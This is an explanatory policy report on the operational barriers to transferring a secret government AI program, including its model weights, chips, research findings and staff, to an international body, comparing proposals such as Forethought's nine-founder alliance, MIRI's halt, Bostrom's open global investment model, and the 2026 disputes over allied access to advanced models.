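# Operational barriers to transferring a classified AI program to international control

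## What would have to be handed over

A classified AI program develops artificial intelligence whose models, methods or results a government protects as official secrets. Some writers on AI policy expect that the most capable systems could come out of a government project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) works through a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can). Other writers want several governments to control the technology together. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international developer, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a coalition of democracies led by the United States.

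Now put the two ideas together. One state, the lead state, builds the leading AI system in secret and afterwards agrees to place it under an international organisation that several states govern, the joint body. The transfer is the handover. Suppose the politics are over and the leaders have signed. Officials then have to carry the agreement out, and they face five things to transfer:

- The model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. They are a computer file, so the lead state can deliver one copy and keep another, and the joint body would have trouble telling.
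- The hardware, meaning the chips and the data centers that house them. Nobody can duplicate a data center in secret overnight, but nobody can move one quickly either. It stands on the territory of some host state, whose police can walk in whatever the treaty says.
- The research findings: training methods, test results, records of what failed. The lead state can't take a finding back once it has shared it.
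- The foreign participants, the officials, inspectors and researchers whom the other member states send. The lead state has to decide whether to trust people whose pasts it can't easily check.
- The existing staff. They know a good deal that nobody ever wrote down, they joined a national program, and they can resign.

A project that is international from the start, as in Forethought's plan, avoids part of this difficulty because its members can agree on custody of the weights before any exist. In a handover, copies of the weights already exist and people already know the program's secrets.

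### Model weights

A modern AI model is a very long calculation. The computer turns text into numbers, combines them with a large store of other numbers, called weights, and turns the result into new text. The weights determine how the model behaves, and they are set by training rather than chosen by a programmer. Training starts from random values. A program has the model predict a piece of data, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, repeating this until the predictions are good. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions.

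A trillion weights, stored in the common format of two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive small enough for a coat pocket. Extrapolating from the growth in computing, Forethought estimates that the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Even if that figure is far too high, much of the difficulty arises because the weights cost so much more to make than to copy. Anyone with the file and the large number of chips needed to run it can use the model without permission, or train it further to remove its safeguards. Forethought's draft treaty therefore defines a "secure" model as one that nobody can steal, even with a state-level cyberattack, and that nobody can realistically alter into an unsafe one.

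The lead state may not know how many copies of the weights exist. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that preventing well-resourced states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. A program that began inside a private company could have had a copy stolen before any government classified it. The lead state might then hand over everything it has in good faith, and the joint body would still not hold the only copy.

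Whoever holds the weights can run the current model. To build the next one, a team also needs the training data, the code and the experience of what didn't work, so the list includes the findings and the staff as separate items.

### Classification, clearance and export control

To classify information is to mark it as an official secret. In the American system, an authorised official picks one of three levels according to the harm disclosure could do: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The classification covers the information and not just the document, so a researcher who remembers a classified training method must still keep it secret after leaving the job.

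A security clearance is a government's finding that it can trust a person with secrets up to a stated level. Investigators look into the person's finances, foreign ties and past conduct, and talk to people who know them. Even with a clearance, a person may see only the secrets their job requires, a rule called need to know. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on cooling systems, for example, may not see how the model was trained. The rule limits what any one spy or careless employee can give away. It also means that few people in a well-run program understand all of it, but the directors of a joint body would have to understand much of it to govern it.

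An AI program can also produce secrets that aren't about AI. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the US National Security Agency (NSA) of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help to break encryption. The Trump administration asked them to pause that work, and intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal it. A joint body with full access to a program's results would receive such findings too.

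Export control laws also restrict which goods and technical knowledge may leave a country, including much that is not classified. Under US law, explaining a technology to a foreign person can count as an export, called a deemed export, even if the conversation takes place inside the United States. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. So even if a training method were declassified, an American engineer's employer might still need a licence before the engineer could explain it to a Dutch colleague.

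The lead state wrote these rules and can change them. Some changes would need an executive's signature, but others would need a vote of the legislature, which could take too long if the handover had to happen within weeks.

### What "international control" can mean

How much of the inventory must be handed over depends on what the states have agreed to, and "international control" can mean at least three arrangements.

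Under a veto over use, the lead state keeps and runs the program, but other states can block certain decisions, such as releasing a model or putting it to military use. Under shared ownership and management, several states hold stakes in the program, sit on its board and appoint some of its managers. Under full possession, the joint body holds the models, the machines and the knowledge, and the lead state is one of its members.

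| | Veto over use | Shared ownership and management | Full possession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Stay with the lead state, behind a lock it can't open alone | Joint custody | The joint body holds every copy; the lead state deletes its own |
| Hardware | Stays put, with an off switch that other states can reach | Shared access, probably with some sites abroad | The joint body controls chips and buildings |
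| Research findings | Test results, enough to judge a proposed use | Test results, plans and some methods | Everything, failed experiments included |
| Foreign participants | A few cleared officials and inspectors | Directors, managers, some researchers | An international staff throughout |
| Existing staff | Stay, and report honestly | Stay, under managers from several states | Change employer or train successors |

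A veto that exists only on paper requires little more than a role in decisions and access to test results, but the lead state can ignore it. The lock and the off switch in the table would make the veto physically enforceable. Forethought proposes both, and says openly that they are meant to guard against defection by the United States, such as seizing the data centers once AGI exists. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches at the data centers. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder part of a split key, a decryption key that can be rebuilt only when a set number of holders act together, in this case two-thirds of the founders.

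The plan names nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Two-thirds of nine is six, so the rule, read literally, would let six of the other eight founders unlock the weights without the United States. Half of the project's computing power would also be outside American territory. The other founders would therefore have much more than a veto, and a lead state that noticed this would presumably insist on a rule that always requires its own part of the key.

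The plan in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) doesn't fit in one column of the table, and a real agreement probably wouldn't either. The plan is based on Intelsat, the international organisation set up to own and run a global satellite communications system. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the votes, enough to settle most questions alone, while the other eight founders together would hold 15 percent. Major decisions, including which company does the work, what principles the AI model must follow and whether to release weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The joint body would own the resulting models as intellectual property but contract their development out to one or more companies. The rationale is that other countries can get most of the benefit from real influence over a small number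 of decisions, with the United States in charge day to day.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose something close to full possession. Their consortium would be the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI, and its signatories would enforce a global moratorium on everyone else. Full possession requires the moratorium because, without it, a lead state that had surrendered its weights and chips could buy new chips, rehire its old researchers and start again.

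For four of the five items, a veto seems the easiest of the three arrangements. The weights are an exception, because one hidden copy defeats a veto as completely as it defeats full possession. Under a veto, the lead state also still runs the buildings and employs the staff who could hide a copy, so the joint body depends more on checking than it would if it took over more of the program.

Even giving foreign leaders the power to shut the program down would be a lot to ask of the United States. In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in the national security agencies. According to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, its central demand on suppliers is that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially modify a system in government use without the government's knowledge and approval. An enforceable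 veto would require the government to let foreign leaders hold a kill switch that it refuses to let its own contractors hold.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

No government acknowledges a program of the kind imagined here. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a secret program might go unacknowledged, but private companies' ownership of the strongest known models is further evidence. Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the American security establishment "runs on AI infrastructure it does not own" and could not replicate. The United States is still the obvious candidate for lead state, since *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power under American control.

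Despite their names, the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office and the Genesis Mission are not secret efforts to build the world's leading AI model. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, explains that the office is the former Chief Digital and AI Office, which manages the department's use of AI. It was renamed after a September order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Genesis Mission is an acknowledged national effort, and ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use* gives its aim as using AI to speed up scientific discovery.

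Government involvement in AI is growing. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). An executive order in June asked developers to give the government 30 days with new models before wider release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme is voluntary and does not require developers to obtain a license, though the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to one model. By August a senior NSA official wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

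The voluntary system may be stricter than it looks. VandeHei reported on December 6 that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge that a Senate bill requiring approval before any advanced model is released would in effect write the administration's current approach into law.

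Oversight of the companies' own controls is looser. Six of them (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed with a White House task force to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, but the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to do its work. It has commissioned a report on AI risk that will cover "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

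None of this gives the government the model weights. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in June that Trump had said he was open to partial public ownership of AI companies. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a faster route through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept national defense contracts and direct scarce supplies to those contracts. Used to its limit, the law might give a government project so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a leading model, without any formal nationalization. Whether the law allows this is disputed, especially without approval from Congress and the courts.

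A handover today would therefore take two transfers, first from the companies to a government and then from that government to a joint body. Planning now could still change what has to be handed over, because companies are deciding where to build data centers and how many copies of their weights to keep. Those decisions will be harder to reverse once a government has classified the work.

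## The case for a handover to allies or to a world body

Most published proposals describe international projects that start from scratch, rather than the handover of a secret program that one state has already built. They still face many of the same problems, and most suggest that governments could solve them if they wanted to badly enough. The proposals differ on which states to admit. Some would admit a few states that the lead state already trusts with secrets, while others would also admit its rivals, because a rival left outside will probably keep building its own AI.

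### A small alliance

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote Forethought's plan for a coalition of democracies. He calls it work in progress, doesn't currently plan to continue the research, and expects many of the details to be wrong. He included them to give people something specific to criticise, and because a sudden change in political mood could lead governments to set up such a project quickly.

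MacAskill chooses five of the nine founders (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) because they form the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that already has arrangements for sharing sensitive information. He chooses the other four because the chip supply chain depends on them, which gives them leverage. Taiwan matters at least as much to that supply chain, but he leaves it out so that China might be more willing to join later. He concedes that the list is unjust to most of the world's population but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any real international control.

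The Five Eyes are the important members for secrecy because they already have a way of sharing secrets. But the plan doesn't explain how an official from one of the other four members, such as South Korea or Germany, would get access to the training methods.

The two-thirds vote required for major decisions may be a weaker check on the United States than it looks. The plan sets aside 23 percent of the shares for later buyers. If only issued shares carry votes, then until the reserved shares are sold the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percent issued, or 67.5 percent of the vote, and could reach two-thirds alone. The real check would be the separate rule about founders, which requires five others to agree.

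Contracting development out to companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, could make a handover considerably easier. If the lead state's program already ran through a contractor, the joint body could take over the contract, and the researchers could keep the same workplace and employer. But the company would still answer to the courts and police of its own country, so taking over the contract wouldn't settle whom the researchers obey.

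MacAskill thinks the United States would join because it would gain a lot and give up fairly little. Its allies would share the cost of training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Foreign researchers might refuse to help one country become dominant but agree to work for several. He expects some of the best American researchers to feel the same way, and to accept strict security more readily in an international project. The United States would also get priority access to the newest chips.

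The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China instead, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, or build a rival "Airbus for AGI". MacAskill admits that many of these moves seem unlikely today, but argues that governments would act differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all their power to whoever built it first.

Some of these reasons are weaker in a handover. A lead state that has built the system has already paid for it and hired the people. It would need its allies' chips and money for the next model, but hardly at all for the one it has. The allies also seem to have too little hardware for a rival project to be a strong threat. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which argues for such a project, the G7 countries without the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's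 H100 chips in October 2025, against 1,079,000 for the United States. The allies are in a stronger position on researchers, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. A lead state that wants to keep such people has some reason to share control with their governments.

MacAskill proposes to handle custody with the split key and the shared kill switches, but neither would deal with a copy that the lead state had made before the handover and kept. He also lists a security drawback, which is that secrets could be harder to protect in an international project than in a purely American one because more participants would be involved.

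#### Intelsat as the model

The voting rules come from Intelsat, the satellite organisation, whose history is better evidence than any draft treaty. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recount that history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In the early 1960s the United States led in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone, but it chose a joint one, largely to win friends in the Cold War. Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962, and the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim agreements two years later.

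The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. For fourteen kinds of important decision it also needed another 12.5 percent, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. If 60 days passed without agreement on some of these, such as budgets and launches, it needed only 8.5 percent more. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them permanently. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously. They launched their first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

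The other members accepted American dominance partly because it was temporary. The interim agreements required new negotiations, and the definitive agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent and took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. MacAskill copies this by putting a time limit on his treaty, which would expire no later than five years after AGI arrives or in 2045, whichever comes first.

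A lead state might accept a handover in stages more readily than one all at once. But with AGI, the first few years could be the ones that matter, and a state that gained an overwhelming advantage in them could refuse to renegotiate. MacAskill and Hadshar ask whether anyone could enforce commitments in that case and leave the question open.

Intelsat is good evidence that allies can govern a strategic technology together, but rather poor evidence that they can take over a secret one. Its members had free access to the inventions and technical data the project produced. But armed forces ran their own classified satellites outside it, and US arms export rules (ITAR) made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information about them. To get round this problem, Forethought suggests either limiting membership to the Five Eyes or giving a few founders full access to the technology and later members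 less.

The 2026 plan needs something like the second solution. The plan invites China to join as a non-founding member and gives a board seat to any country with more than 1 percent of the investment. The founders could vote to keep China out, but if they didn't, a Chinese governor would help oversee the program. The plan doesn't specify what that governor could see.

#### A partnership that America runs

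Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership of the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. This would require less of the lead state and so face fewer obstacles. His model is the F-35 fighter program, in which allies pay in and receive contracts, technology and aircraft according to their tier. Washington would make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others, whose main power would be to complain or leave.

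The data centers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect the buildings and networks and vet the staff. This would avoid the need for a foreign host state or a new clearance system, but the allies' powers would fall short of a veto. If a lead state already ran its program this way, calling the allies' admission a "handover" would overstate the change.

On espionage, Belfield argues that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence and military technology with allies that have convinced it they can protect such secrets. He expects this level of security to hurt recruitment, retention and the speed of research, however. Many government sites require staff to be citizens, or even to have been born in the country, and to have no close family or friends in hostile states. Staff may also need permission to attend a conference abroad, and may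 work in small windowless rooms without their phones. He ranks an allied project second for security, behind a purely national one and ahead of a corporate one, and last of the three for feasibility.

The allies in Belfield's proposal might also want the model weights. He would let the project send copies to licensed companies or agencies in each country, while an international agency watched for illicit copying and dangerous retraining. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under inspection. The comparison fails on detecting theft, which matters most here, because inspectors can weigh uranium to find out whether any is missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place.

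Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes a similar coalition from a more hawkish starting point. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts a government-led AGI effort that he calls "The Project". In his plan, as summarised in the anonymous reading notes *AGI as National Security*, companies join the national effort more or less voluntarily, democracies form a coalition modelled on the Quebec Agreement (the wartime pact on atomic work between Britain and the United States), and a separate regime limits the technology's spread to everyone else. He seems to propose a Quebec-style pact, though as a precedent rather than a worked-out scheme for custody or staffing. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked the forecasts in May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones were holding up, but the companies had not merged and no coordinated coalition had formed.

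### A body that includes rivals

MacAskill grants the main objection to an alliance, which is that his coalition would be less legitimate than a project led by the United Nations and less likely to include China. He writes that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. He still prefers the alliance because he thinks it is more feasible, less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council, and less dependent on concessions to authoritarian governments.

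For people who think superintelligence could kill everyone, that is a bad trade. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds this view, estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* how much delay partial agreements would provide. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce a halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. By the same reasoning, a handover to allies would bring one leading program under shared control but leave a rival's program a few months behind.

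Belfield draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. He thinks a joint American and Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable, because the risk of espionage and theft would be too high. He would keep China outside the project and reassure it with inspections and edited test results. He also argues that a secret first strike would be harder to plan if several governments and companies had to agree to it. Inspections might calm a government that fears a surprise attack, but they would do little to reassure one that fears permanent inferiority.

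#### A halt first

Under MIRI's proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility, with inspectors on site at first. The agreement wouldn't create a joint laboratory, but a globally monitored development project might come later, as one condition for lifting the ban. The ban comes first because nobody, including an international body, knows how to make a superintelligent system safe.

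This avoids most of the handover. Nobody gives up model weights, no foreign scientist has to work in a secret laboratory, and each state can use its own intelligence services to check on the others. Staff stay in their own countries, under a ban on certain research. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to do that research, few enough that interviews and whistleblower protection could help police the ban. It accepts that inspections might leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead.

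MIRI's plan is less suited to a secret program that has already finished its model. MIRI wants to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, and says that once one exists, governments must control its use as well as further training. That would take more intrusive measures than the agreement contains. If the lead state already has such a system, the halt would also have to include some arrangement for the model's weights.

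Rivals might also refuse to cooperate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *The Coalition* (2025) responds by citing former enemies that formed military alliances when a common threat became urgent. The argument works only if governments see AI as that kind of threat, and MIRI judged that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

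#### One laboratory for the world

The idea that an international authority should own the dangerous facilities outright goes back at least to the 1946 American plan for atomic energy. Hausenloy and colleagues revive it for AI, and they say more about staff than most such proposals do. Their consortium would work at one highly secure site in a neutral country, such as Singapore, with its important systems cut off from the internet. Each scientist would see only part of the research. Scientists would also undergo strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", face prison for breaking secrecy, and promise not to do similar work after they left.

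They also recognize that inclusion may weaken security. They would invite every country to join the moratorium but let only a few people into the advanced research, chosen on the basis of expertise, conflicts of interest, security and national balance. Even researchers from member states would get results only after a review. This might satisfy a country that wants cheap medicines and a safer world, but the United States and China would presumably want their own people involved in the advanced research.

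Somebody then has to vet those people. A serious background check uses police, tax and intelligence records, and the Chinese government holds most of these records for Chinese applicants. Hausenloy and colleagues don't explain whose records the consortium would use, or whose courts would imprison a scientist who leaked secrets. *Taking control* (2023) proposes the same consortium and also calls for both security clearances and researchers from around the world, which raises the same difficulty.

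Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the wartime American atomic program, as evidence that a large project can be kept secret. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak and stayed secret from the public. But Soviet intelligence had sources inside it, which makes it an awkward example for a laboratory that would admit rivals.

The consortium would begin by experimenting with the largest existing models. Hausenloy and colleagues don't say how it would obtain them, or what would happen to the copies their developers kept.

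#### A United Nations organisation

Christoph (2024), in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, wants the joint body to operate under the United Nations, with a ban on unauthorised AGI development and its own research program. He argues that major powers that stayed outside could build unregulated systems or set up a competing organisation with weaker safety standards. To draw them in, he would give each leading AI nation 100 base votes, against 50 or 25 for the others, and the United States and China might jointly lead compliance checks.

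Critical decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, and no member or coalition could cast more than 40 percent of them. Christoph must mean standing blocs, since any two-thirds majority would itself be a coalition with more than 40 percent. The United States would still go from controlling its program to being one voter among many, which is a much larger concession than MacAskill asks for.

Oversight is the most developed part of the design. Inspectors would visit high-risk sites every three months, and nearly a third of all inspections would be unannounced. The organisation could also order the shutdown of a dangerous system, but the order would work only if the state hosting the data center let someone carry it out.

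Christoph would require background checks and clearances for everyone involved, but doesn't say which government would grant them. His security rules cover encryption, biometric locks and surveillance, but not who would hold the model weights. He also wants a public database of test results and a classification system for sensitive details. That is reasonable, but it would be hard to decide which results to publish and which to classify, and the lead state would want to make that decision itself for a program full of secrets.

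### How far each proposal gets

Judged as plans for a handover, the five worked-out proposals have different gaps:

| Proposal | Problems it answers | Problems it names but leaves open | Problems it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-founder alliance | Ownership, voting, shared custody, a physical check on the host state | Whether the weights can be split; sharing knowledge with military uses | Proof that no other copy remains; clearing foreign staff |
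| US-led partnership | Site security and vetting, by leaving both to the United States | Loss of staff; monitoring of licensed copies | Any way to stop the United States short of leaving |
| US–China halt | Chips and large training runs | Leaks through inspection; control of a dangerous model that already exists | Transfer of weights and staff, since there is no joint laboratory at first |
| Single world laboratory | Location, compartments, rules for staff | Inclusion against security | How it gets existing models; who vets the staff |
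| United Nations organisation | Votes, inspections, emergency powers | Vetting; refusal by major powers | Custody of the weights; which government grants clearances |

Time is a problem for all of them. Intelsat took two years to go from an American law to a signed agreement, even though the United States was eager and there was no secret program to transfer. Christoph allows five to seven years before his organisation is fully running, and Belfield expects institutions like his to take years or decades. A lead state that agreed to a handover in a crisis would have to start with people who already held clearances and channels that already carried secrets. That favours the Five Eyes as the first recipients, even for someone who thinks the joint body should eventually include China.

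## The case against a handover

Some critics want the lead state to keep its program to itself because they expect any wider group, even the Five Eyes, to leak. Others oppose having a state program at all. They would leave AI to companies and let foreigners buy shares in them, so that no government ever has a secret program to hand over.

### More members, more leaks

A program can lose its secrets through its people, its buildings or its computer networks, and every state that joins adds more of each. A new member needs officials to read the briefings, a secure place to store the documents, and probably a connection to the program's computers. A spy needs to exploit only the weakest of these. The lead state can tighten its own security, but it has no authority to dismiss a careless official in another member's government.

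Adding governments could quickly raise the risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each government has a 3 percent chance per year of leaking something vital, and that one government's leak doesn't make another's more likely. Over five years, the chance of at least one leak would be 14 percent for a program run by one government and 75 percent for a program run by nine.

A leak is also permanent, because nobody can make a rival forget how to train a model. This is a reason to wait, since a lead state that keeps its secrets this year can still share them next year. The US Congress acted on a similar fear in the McMahon Act of 1946, which cut off even Britain from atomic secrets.

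In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) shares the worry about leaks, although he would rather AGI be built by companies than by a national program. He doubts that an international laboratory could prevent espionage if its staff came from all over the world and some had diplomatic protection. A government can expel a diplomat it catches spying but usually can't prosecute one. Bostrom thinks even a broad coalition of allies might find preventing espionage daunting.

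Some recent evidence suggests that wider access brings leaks. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to a small group of companies and agencies. That month Fortune (2026) reported that a group of outsiders had been using it since its release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's access with details from an earlier leak to guess where the model was. But being able to use a model is much less than having its weights. The outsiders also got in through a contractor rather than a foreign government, and a purely national program would have contractors too.

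American officials also worried about companies in allied countries. *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations with early access, and that officials considered export controls because they believed some had links to China. Askhoma's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy*, a repost of a Wired story, names SK Telecom as one of the suspected organisations. SK Telecom replied that the anonymous claims lacked verified facts. These accounts of officials' fears are hardly evidence that an ally leaked anything.

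The risk that extra members add depends on how well the lead state keeps secrets by itself. If its own chance of a leak over the five years were 60 percent instead of 14, adding the same eight allies would raise the total to about 88 percent. The allies would then add 28 points of risk rather than 61. People who believe that a determined rival will steal the secrets anyway therefore have less reason to keep allies out.

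The calculation also assumes that every member holds something vital, but a joint body could be designed so that not every member does. In an online discussion of Forethought's Intelsat study, a reader objected that a multilateral project would find it hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. The authors replied that some spread might be good, because it would keep power from concentrating. They suggested limiting membership, requiring strong security from members and contractors, and sharing less than Intelsat did, for example by giving each founder only an encrypted piece of the weights. They also argued that countries inside the project would have less reason to build leading systems of their own and perhaps publish them.

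Sharing less seems the best of these replies, since a government with an encrypted fragment and a vote has little to leak, though it also has little information to guide its vote. The argument about incentives addresses what members themselves might do, but the critics mostly fear what a rival could steal from them. The reply that some spread is good will not reassure anyone who wants to protect the lead state's advantage.

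### What allies could get in 2026

In 2026, America's allies asked for much less than a handover. They wanted to use and test restricted models while the companies kept the weights, and even that was often difficult.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Mythos in April and found that it could break into poorly protected systems. The European Union waited longer for access. IAPP reported that OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a model while Anthropic was still holding back. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that Anthropic would give the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Less than two weeks later, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The law firm HSF Kramer describes this as the first use of export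 controls to restrict foreign access to leading AI models.

Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An American official called exempting even a G7 ally "completely illogical" in a New York Post story that Awesome Capital reposted as *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026). G7 leaders discussed giving a few "trusted partners" access, diplomats told Reuters (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026), but the summit produced nothing conclusive.

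The ban lasted less than three weeks. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the government first restored Mythos 5 only to selected American companies and agencies, then lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

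Allies regained access slowly. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, three months after the offer, and without the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Britain's institute didn't get version 5.1 before its release either, although comparable American organisations did. It was the first major model the institute had missed, according to a Financial Times report described in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic didn't explain why, so outsiders can't tell whether it was following the government's wishes. OpenAI let the same institute test GPT-6 Astra before release that month, which suggests that much still depended on the company.

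These events suggest how a handover might go wrong after the leaders have signed an agreement, though they don't prove that the officials were right about leaks. Officials who wouldn't let British companies use a model would presumably be slow to give the British government a share of its weights. Allies also learned that Washington could withdraw access overnight. DW reported that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch", which is also the name of the device that MacAskill would give the allies.

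Secrecy protects a lead from theft, but keeping allies out has drawbacks for the United States as well. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by TNW, thinks the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, so a program that excludes it may lose some of its best testers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that the restrictions encourage allies to build their own models or rely on models with published weights, many of them Chinese. A group of British companies has already announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Chatham House adds that restrictions won't fully stop the technology from spreading.

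### Shares in a company instead

Bostrom proposes an alternative to both a national program and a joint one. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI under the laws of a host country, probably the United States, and people and governments around the world buy shares in them. He thinks the present situation is already fairly close to this, so the model is partly an argument against nationalising the companies.

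In one full version, a single American company lists its shares on a stock exchange. Even rivals such as China may buy them, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. The American government can still ban unsafe products or halt development, but it promises not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

Bostrom argues for a corporate model largely because it could be set up faster than an international organisation. Corporate law already exists, and courts and investors know how it works, whereas states would have to negotiate a treaty and then find out whether the new organisation functioned. Private investors could supply the money. The people who run and own today's AI companies would have less reason to resist this model than nationalisation, and wealthy, influential shareholders would have a personal reason to oppose any later seizure.

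Bostrom compares his model with three alternatives. An American Manhattan Project for AGI would exclude about 96 percent of the world's population from ownership and influence. A project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, would include more countries, but it would need huge public funding, might be too slow to compete, and would face the problem of espionage. A new Intelsat would be closer to his model, since Intelsat's members invested money and earned a return, but it would still need a treaty and government funds. Bostrom grants that other countries might find an official partnership of governments more legitimate than an American company, and that it might spare them American taxes on their profits.

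He also admits that shares wouldn't currently persuade America's rivals to abandon their own programs. At best they would make those programs somewhat smaller or less urgent. So the model might ease the race a little, but it can't replace an agreement to stop the race.

#### What a foreign shareholder would control

Foreign shareholders would get a claim on profits and some say in choosing the board, but not the model's weights. The board normally appoints the managers, who decide which researchers to hire and who may access the model. A foreign government with 20 percent of the shares would have only indirect influence over those decisions.

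It might not even have 20 percent of the votes. Bostrom shows how profits and control could be separated by describing three classes of shares that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If foreigners owned 60 million one-vote shares, and Americans owned 39 million one-vote shares and 1 million 1,000-vote shares, the foreigners would be entitled to 60 percent of the profits but have only about 5.5 percent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to spread profits and control widely, and suggests that the United States could offer shares with more votes to countries that cooperate with it. The United States would still decide whether to make that offer.

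Existing law could shrink foreign influence further. Bostrom himself notes that in US defense companies, a government committee can block foreign investors from taking a controlling stake, and sometimes a large minority stake, or limit their votes and access to information. If an AI company's work became secret, the government would have an obvious reason to apply the same limits to its foreign shareholders, who would then lose influence just when they most wanted it. The government could also insist on vetting the technical staff. Its June order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, so foreign shareholders had little reason to expect better treatment.

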